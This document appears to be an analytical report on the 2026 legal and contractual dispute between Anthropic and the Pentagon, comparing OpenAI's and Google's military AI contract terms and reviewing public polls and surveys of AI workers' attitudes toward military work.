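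Michael and Anthropic kept negotiating after the public break, and the Pentagon told the company "we are very close here". Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, took this as a sign that nobody really feared sabotage. Her inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a signed contract allowing all lawful uses would have removed much of the Pentagon's stated worry.

### Two courts and two answers

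Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had issued designations against it under two different laws. On August 27 Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

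On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority did not find Anthropic's lack of a kill switch decisive, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced a contract term.

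The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the appeals court applied a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. The judges did disagree about motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated for Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court found that it had acted because the company refused a contract term. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20 while that request was pending, Morse (2026) argues that the court's record makes a rehearing likely.

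Respondents in the March polls assessed Anthropic's conduct before any judge had ruled on whether the designation was lawful or what had motivated it.

### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Trump's post, and explained it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three "red lines" and wrote that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. It also published some of the clauses, and added two more on March 2 after criticism. The table compares them with Anthropic's limits.

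| Text | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's standard term | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |
| Anthropic's usage policy | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance |
| OpenAI's red lines | No use to direct autonomous weapons | No mass domestic surveillance |
| OpenAI's contract, February 28 | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with the listed laws |
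| Clauses added March 2 | No change announced | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |

OpenAI's red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the published contract clause applies only where another rule requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons doesn't require a person to approve every attack, so the clause might not cover some autonomous weapons. A reader who saw only the red line would think the contract excluded them all.

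OpenAI responds that the clause isn't the only protection. It runs its models only in the cloud, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on computers inside the weapon. It also keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring around the model, and has its own staff involved. The cloud restriction seems to rule out a drone that carries the model on board and fights after losing its connection. It less clearly rules out a connected drone that gets its targets from a model in the cloud, so the contract's wording would matter in that case.

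OpenAI also wrote that later changes in the law would not loosen the contract, because it refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text supports this for the Pentagon's testing rules, since it cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control gives no date.

The March 2 amendment covers personal data that the government buys, which was Amodei's main example of Anthropic's worries about surveillance. But it forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it doesn't clearly cover another worry that Anthropic raised during its negotiations with the Pentagon, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. OpenAI added that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement. That assurance appears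 in OpenAI's explanation but not in the two clauses it quoted.

The deal is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The monitoring tool in Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, can't intervene in what the model does, and Anthropic can't see the tool's results. OpenAI runs its own safeguards and can update them, so in principle it is better able to interrupt a military use. The Pentagon could reply that a company that has agreed to all lawful uses has less reason to interrupt one. If so, the companies differed mainly in what they agreed to, rather than in what they could do to the software.

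Few voters will have compared these clauses. Both companies said they opposed mass surveillance and the use of their current models in fully autonomous weapons, and both called the Pentagon the "Department of War". Someone who read only the announcements would have had trouble telling the two positions apart, except that one company had signed and the other had lost its contracts.

### Downloads and a boycott

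The public reaction seemed to favor Anthropic. Downloads of Claude rose, and some users organized a boycott of ChatGPT. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) on February 27, Anthropic thanked members of the public for their support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the stricter terms of March 2 after what The Intercept (2026) called widespread criticism of the original ones.

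This is evidence about what people did, which most framing research lacks. But it is observational, and too much happened at once to isolate the effect of any wording. Within about a day, Trump attacked Anthropic, Hegseth designated it a security risk, and OpenAI took a contract with the Pentagon. American forces were also in combat. Amodei (2026) wrote of "major combat operations" in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published on March 5, and apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post about the events of February 27, so Anthropic's own messages were changing too.

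A person might have deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI took a contract just after its rival had lost one, because they disliked Trump, or because the wording on surveillance was vague. Only the last reason concerns the text. Others may have downloaded Claude out of curiosity after a week of headlines about it. The amendment of March 2 also does little to isolate the effect of wording, since OpenAI changed its actual commitments along with its description of them. If the criticism eased afterwards, better terms, better wording and the passage of time could each explain it.

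Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis found that framing has negligible effects on behavior, so wording is the least likely of these explanations for a visible change in behavior. A larger cause, such as the contract itself, is more likely.

A boycott can also matter a lot to a company but provide almost no evidence about average opinion, because a tiny share of the public can cause a burst of downloads. Suppose 100 million Americans use ChatGPT and a rival app gets 100,000 downloads a day (invented figures). If one in 200 ChatGPT users tries the rival over the next week, that adds 500,000 downloads, or about 71,000 a day. The rival's daily downloads would rise by about 70%, but a poll of 1,500 adults would include only about three of the people responsible.

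### Polls taken after the announcements

Two advocacy groups released polls on the issues in the dispute, both conducted March 6 to 8. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that works on AI policy, published one by Morning Consult, which Rocco's *New Poll* (2026) summarizes. Demand Progress published the other, by Data for Progress, in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). Neither press release names who paid for the poll or quotes the questions in full, but both groups had a position to defend. Demand Progress campaigns against warrantless surveillance, and ARI's president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation.

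The third poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came from Quinnipiac University, which had no stake in the dispute. It used telephone interviews with a random sample and short questions, such as "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?"

| Pollster | Dates in March | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 6 to 8 | 2,200 adults | Lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment rather than being left entirely to AI | 75% agree |
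| Morning Consult | 6 to 8 | 2,200 adults | AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of Americans | 76% concerned |
| Data for Progress | 6 to 8 | 1,251 likely voters | Government power to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations | 53% against |
| Data for Progress | 6 to 8 | 1,251 likely voters | Government power to force unrestricted access to AI for analyzing citizens' personal data | 66% against |
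| Quinnipiac University | 19 to 23 | 1,397 adults | Military using AI to select military targets | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University | 19 to 23 | 1,397 adults | Military using AI in surveillance for security purposes | 45% support, 44% oppose |

Respondents could agree with Morning Consult's statement on lethal force and still support Hegseth, so the result is weaker evidence of support for Anthropic than it appears. Few officials would probably disagree with the statement. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and hardly anyone in the dispute argued for leaving lethal force "entirely" to AI.

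The same firm had asked a stricter question for ITIF in February, and 81% of both Democrats and Republicans said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. Anyone who believes that should also want "meaningful human judgment", so ARI's weaker statement should have drawn more agreement, but it drew less. The phrase may sound like jargon, or opinion may have shifted in the nine days between the polls, but separate polls can't show which explanation is right.

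The surveillance results differ more, and so do the questions. Quinnipiac mentioned security, a purpose most people approve of, and didn't say whom the military would be watching. ARI asked about "unprecedented" surveillance of American citizens. It also asked about concern, and people can be concerned about surveillance but still support it. Since 76% were concerned and 45% were in favor, at least a fifth of Americans were probably both, if the two samples reflect the same public.

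Demand Progress's headline overstates its poll. The question was whether the government should be able to force companies to hand over their AI, and a voter can oppose that while wanting the military to buy AI from willing sellers. The wording also favors opposition because it describes the access as "unrestricted", whereas the Pentagon asked for all lawful uses. The 53% majority on military operations is thin, since the margin of error with 1,251 respondents is at least 2.8 points. The 13-point difference between military operations and personal data is more informative, because the demand on companies is the same but the purpose differs. For personal data, 52% of Republicans opposed the demand.

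Support differed widely by party in the Quinnipiac poll, even though the question named no politician or company. Using AI to select military targets was supported by 56% of Republicans, 36% of independents and 20% of Democrats. That is another reason to doubt that Hegseth's name alone produced the 64-point gap in the Change Research poll. But Republicans and Democrats may have been following cues here as well. By late March many people had heard about the dispute, and "the military" meant one commanded by Trump.

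The youngest adults were the most opposed. Among those born from 1997 to 2008, 24% supported AI target selection and 69% opposed it, while 49% of baby boomers supported it and 40% opposed it. The youngest group also used AI the most, which fits the finding by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues that familiarity with AI does little to raise support for autonomous weapons.

The published results include no figures from before the dispute for the same military questions, so the polls can't show whether any announcement changed opinion. They measured opinion only afterwards, using several wordings.

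### The choice a question offers

*AI Crosstabs* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), included no question about the US military's use of AI. The closest question, asked on June 10 and 11, was about the main goal of AI policy. In response, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. This result is weak evidence of support for military AI, because someone can want to keep a technology from rivals without wanting their own army to use it.

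The same poll shows how much the alternatives in a question matter. It offered respondents a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, in almost identical words, in two different pairings. The ban was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no new regulation and by 21% when it was mandatory safety measures. This 42-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", but it comes from the alternatives, not the label. A person who likes safety measures best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first pairing and reject it in the second without changing their mind.

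The same could happen in questions about Anthropic and the Pentagon. If the only choices are a company's rules and the military's, respondents who would prefer Congress to set the rules have to pick the option they dislike less. Some support for Anthropic may therefore reflect distrust of the Pentagon, and some support for the Pentagon may reflect distrust of Anthropic. A poll that added Congress as a third choice would show how much of each side's support comes from people who want that side to decide.

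### How to test an announcement

Measuring the effect of wording alone would require an experiment that randomizes the text of an announcement and keeps the company's conduct the same. All participants could read that an unnamed AI company had signed a contract with the Pentagon. One group would read that the system "will not be used to direct autonomous weapons", another that it "is not intended for" that purpose, and a third a clause like OpenAI's, which prohibits that use only where existing rules require human control. With 1,000 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect differences in support of about 6 percentage points.

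The survey should also ask readers whether the contract would let the Pentagon use the system in a weapon that fires without anyone approving the target. The first text rules this out, but the others might allow it. If readers of all three versions say no and support the contract equally, the company gets the same approval from the weaker texts while committing to less. If readers notice the difference and support falls, they are responding to the terms, and any gap is better described as an information effect.

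A second experiment could compare the effects of a company's wording and its conduct. Half the participants would read that the company signed the contract and half that it refused, and within each half people would see either a plain or a reassuring explanation. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could detect an average effect of wording or conduct as small as about 6 points. If signing or refusing shifted opinion by 20 points and the explanation by 2, that would suggest the consumer reaction of early 2026 was mostly a judgment on what the companies did. The experiment could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 12 points in how well the reassuring explanation works for a company that signs and one that refuses. A company choosing its words after a controversial deal would want to know about smaller differences, but detecting them would require a much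 larger sample.

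## Company announcements and employee opinion

Employees have more influence over an AI company than poll respondents do, because a company can't easily replace everyone who builds its systems. In 2018, staff protests led Google to give up a Pentagon contract. In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI protested, but both companies still signed with the Pentagon. Employees may have grown more comfortable with military work since 2018, or they may have lost the power to stop it. Letters and resignations can't show which happened, because they come only from employees who object.

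### CSET's experiment

The closest thing to a randomized test comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses (4%). Overall, 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40% were neutral and just under a quarter were negative.

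In the experiment, 118 of these people each read about one invented Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. When the contract was for US disaster relief, 86% (18 of 21) were willing to work on it, compared with 42% (8 of 19) when it was for US combat. The gap was 44 points, about the smallest that groups of this size can reliably detect, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 71 points. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Average willingness was also clearly higher for relief than for combat when the researchers added two similar groups whose projects involved US allies.

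The gap reflects a difference in the work itself, not just in how the two contracts were labeled. The relief project used machine learning to predict extreme weather, while the combat project used it in augmented reality headsets that make soldiers more effective. Distaste for fighting may not explain the whole gap, because people were also less willing to work on the Pentagon's back-office software, which doesn't hurt anyone, than on disaster relief.

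One comparison in the experiment is closer to a test of wording, though CSET designed it to test geographic scope. One group read that the headsets were part of an initiative "to assist U.S. combat efforts", and another that they were part of an initiative with US allies "to enhance global security", a much milder description of the same equipment. Average willingness did not differ significantly between the US and allied versions of the projects. But the two headset groups had 19 and 27 people, so comparing them could reliably detect only a gap of about 42 points or more. The descriptions differed in fact as well as wording, since only the milder one mentioned allies.

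A better test would vary the stated purpose while keeping the technology and engineering work the same. Armies use weather forecasts for both disaster relief and combat, so half the sample could read that a forecasting model will support relief and half that it will support combat. Detecting a 20-point gap would take about 100 people per version, which means roughly 5,000 emails at CSET's response rate.

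### Who answered

CSET ran one true wording test, on its survey invitation. Some people got a version that left out "defense" and "security" when describing the topic. Their response rate was slightly higher than for the original invitation, but both rates were between 3% and 4%. Aiken and colleagues take this as a sign that few people responded because AI professionals rarely answer surveys, not because the military topic put them off.

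That is plausible, but the test was small. CSET sent each round of trial invitations to only 300 people. Even with 300 people per wording, the test could reliably detect only a large increase in the reply rate, from about 3% to about 8%. It also measured whether people replied to an email, not whether the wording changed their view of military work.

The low response rate matters more for the overall percentages than for the experiment. If people who dislike military work were half as likely as others to answer, the true share with a negative view would be close to 40% instead of just under a quarter. Random assignment keeps the comparison between contracts fair among those who answered, but other engineers may react differently. The questionnaire also defined the Pentagon partly in the Pentagon's own words, as providing the forces "needed to deter war and ensure our nation's security". Everyone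 got this definition, so it can't explain the gap between projects, but it may have made answers a little more favorable.

CSET's records of the survey are inconsistent. *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, a later CSET summary, gives 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%.

### Which military work engineers reject

RAND, a research institute that does a lot of work for the US government, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. They worked in Silicon Valley, worked for defense contractors, or had graduated from leading computer science departments. The US Department of Defense paid for the study, according to its *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, and only 1.1% of the people RAND contacted responded.

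RAND asked engineers about military uses of AI that differed in how destructive they were, how far they kept soldiers from the battlefield and how much humans supervised them. Most engineers were comfortable with most uses. They were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses, which included auditing payments and using force to intercept enemy drones. However, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. CSET describes respondents as "uniformly uncomfortable" with this, which overstates the result, since more than a quarter did not say they were uncomfortable.

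Edwards (2022) reports in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* that nearly 90% of the engineers surveyed thought military force would be justified to defend the US and its NATO allies against aggression. Yet at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, so general opposition to war doesn't explain their discomfort.

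Academic researchers seem to be more opposed. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a fall 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, with a response rate of 17%. Each person rated their support for other researchers in their country doing two of three kinds of military work, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

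| Work by other researchers | Average rating | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance technology for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics | +0.5 | 6% |

Jungherr and colleagues found the same pattern among the public, but the researchers surveyed felt much more strongly about weapons. They also trusted the military less. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the US rated their trust in the US military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73, compared with 1.56 among the American public.

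Zhang and colleagues also asked opponents what they would do if their own organization took on the work. For lethal autonomous weapons, 42% of opponents, or 31% of all respondents, said they would resign or threaten to. CSET's experiment gave a similar list of actions to all respondents, whatever they thought of the project. Resigning was one of the least popular answers, even for the battlefield headsets, where the most common answer was to avoid working on them. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but an engineer who would quit over a lethal autonomous weapon may well just ask for a different assignment when the project is a headset.

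These answers are about hypothetical projects. CSET also asked whether concerns about the Pentagon had ever affected people's decisions at work, but that question relied on their own accounts of the past. CSET suggests that its question about willingness measured behavior and RAND's question about comfort measured attitudes, but CSET's respondents only said whether they would work on a hypothetical contract. No survey of similar size seems to have asked AI companies' staff about military work since the contracts of 2026.

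### Principles as reassurance

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan had led Project Maven, the program Google staff protested against. He said that if the principles had existed when Maven began, "maybe we would have a different outcome". CSET's survey, which began the following month, gives some idea of whether he was right.

Sixty-seven percent of the respondents were not at all familiar with the principles. After getting a link to the text, over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to work on Pentagon projects, and nearly all the others said they were more willing. Only 72 people answered, so these shares could easily be off by 10 points, and people are poor judges of what influences them. Still, if a substantial minority really was more willing, the principles did some good among the few people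 who had heard of them.

Among respondents who felt positive about Pentagon work, 40% said a greater threat from adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. The negative group was more interested in projects without combat uses (45%). A company trying to win over reluctant staff would therefore probably do better to limit what it builds than to talk about China, although public opinion in Gallup's poll shifted a lot at the prospect of rivals building weapons first.

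More than three-quarters of CSET's respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, while only a minority trusted the US military to do so. Staff may therefore find a company announcement more convincing than the same promise from the Pentagon, though nobody has tested this.

### From Project Maven to the 2026 letters

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that detects and classifies objects in images, and gave Google an 18-month contract. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". Several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers a year later and found that 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

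The protests of 2026 began during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint open letter asking their companies to refuse military use of their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Around the same time, Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, organized an internal petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner describes the campaign in his July 2026 essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

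| Protest | Signatures | Aim | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Pichai, 2018 | More than 3,000 | Leave Project Maven | Did not renew the contract |
| Petition to Dean, February 2026 | About 250 | Help Dean resist a Pentagon deal without limits | Signed a deal in April |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | More than 600 | Reject the Pentagon partnership | Signed within days |

The smaller numbers in 2026 don't show that opposition had shrunk. Turner's petition went only to staff at DeepMind and Google Research, who collected the signatures within a day or two. People may also have been more afraid to sign, or less hopeful, since Google had already ignored a large petition about its work for immigration agencies. The staff had also changed. In CSET's survey, concerns about the Pentagon most often affected people's choices of where to work and which projects to join. If opponents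 of military work avoid or leave companies that do it, the staff there will become more favorable to it on average without anyone changing their mind.

The objections had also become more specific. The 2018 letter rejected the whole "business of war", while Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's deal, but wrote that AI has an important role in national security. She objected that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they got. Both could presumably have accepted some military contracts, so a survey that asked only whether they favored military AI would not have recorded what they objected to.

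### What staff objected to and what Google told them

Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the April contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I Feel Ashamed of My Work"; Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report, the main limit is that the Pentagon may not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Read literally, the oversight condition applies to both uses, so the contract might allow domestic mass surveillance with oversight. Turner considers these restrictions even weaker than OpenAI's.

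Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI, and little knowledge of that use. In response to the BBC's report, a Google spokesperson said the company follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes its AI Principles and acceptable use policy. This may be true, but Kirsch was worried about how the Pentagon uses the AI after the contract is signed, which a review before signing doesn't address.

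According to Turner, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner calls this a denial, since Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 post that introduced principles without the ban on weapons. Hassabis may have meant that nothing had changed since that post. The company had kept the name "AI Principles" after changing the list, so the same sentence could reassure a recent hire and anger someone who remembered the 2018 version.

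Turner also complains that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't sign and largely ignored his warnings that it would. He says Hassabis passed his proposal on to two senior policy staff, who left it unattended until the deal was done. This is Turner's account, and managers may have had reasons they couldn't share during a negotiation.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who resigned in October, posted news articles in internal channels about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. By her account, Google deleted posts containing the word "genocide" because its policies prohibit "aggressive language". A rule against harsh terms tends to favor the side that describes the contract as cloud services, though Google could reasonably want civil discussion at work, and "genocide" is a serious legal accusation.

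These resignations are observational evidence and don't isolate the effect of any announcement. Liguori objected to Google's work for Israel as well as for the Pentagon. In her resignation letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she also argued that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would be "a net evil". Better wording in the Pentagon contract would probably not have kept her at Google. It might have kept Turner, who had proposed better terms, but only if the terms themselves had changed.

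Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director quit in June over the military contracts. By August, several employees had publicly said that they resigned over the April deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Employees who were satisfied with the company's explanations had no reason to tell reporters, so the public record can't show how many there were.

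It also can't show how many unhappy people kept quiet. Liguori told the BBC that staff feared retaliation, though Google says it forbids retaliation and has safe channels for raising concerns. Google employees also sign a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticize Google after leaving. If more former employees now speak out, it may be because doing so has become safer, not because discontent has grown.

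### Bargaining power

A company weighs the harm protesters can do to it against what it would lose by refusing the contract, so it can ignore a protest that most of its staff agree with and give in to one that few support. Even in 2018, protest didn't always work. Microsoft employees called on their company to drop its bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract, but Microsoft kept bidding and won it in 2019. In CSET's survey the next year, 46% of respondents thought their input mattered for their company's funding decisions and 35% disagreed.

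Refusing the Pentagon had become much more expensive by 2026. In 2018, Google could leave Project Maven and lose only one pilot contract, but Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms had put all its federal business at risk. If an employee protest would cost Google $100 million in departures and delays in either year (an invented figure), that could outweigh a $20 million contract in 2018, but not the same contract plus the risk of losing billions in government business in 2026. Google's decision would differ even if its employees' opinions hadn't changed.

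The Pentagon also had more suppliers to choose from. On May 1 it named eight companies, including Google, in agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). If Google alone had refused, it would have lost the business and the military would still have had AI. Google and OpenAI staff tried to address this problem in a joint letter. They argued that the Pentagon was pressuring each company with the fear that the other would give in, and that this works only if neither knows the other's position. But OpenAI announced its agreement on February 27, within about a day of the letter.

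Turner judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI companies depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought ten such people, or even one, might have enough leverage, so he concentrated on Dean, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google still made its own deal. Turner believes Dean could have stopped it, but that is hard to know, since Dean may have objected privately and lost.

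Dean left Google in August to form a startup with three colleagues. Turner welcomed this as honoring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information links it to the Pentagon deal. Axios reported that several other top researchers had already left for competing laboratories while Google's next major model was months behind schedule. Losing these researchers probably hurt Google more than losing the engineers who quit in protest. But researchers who move to a rival with its own Pentagon contract give Google no reason to reconsider military work, and a company can keep such people by paying them more, without changing any military contract.
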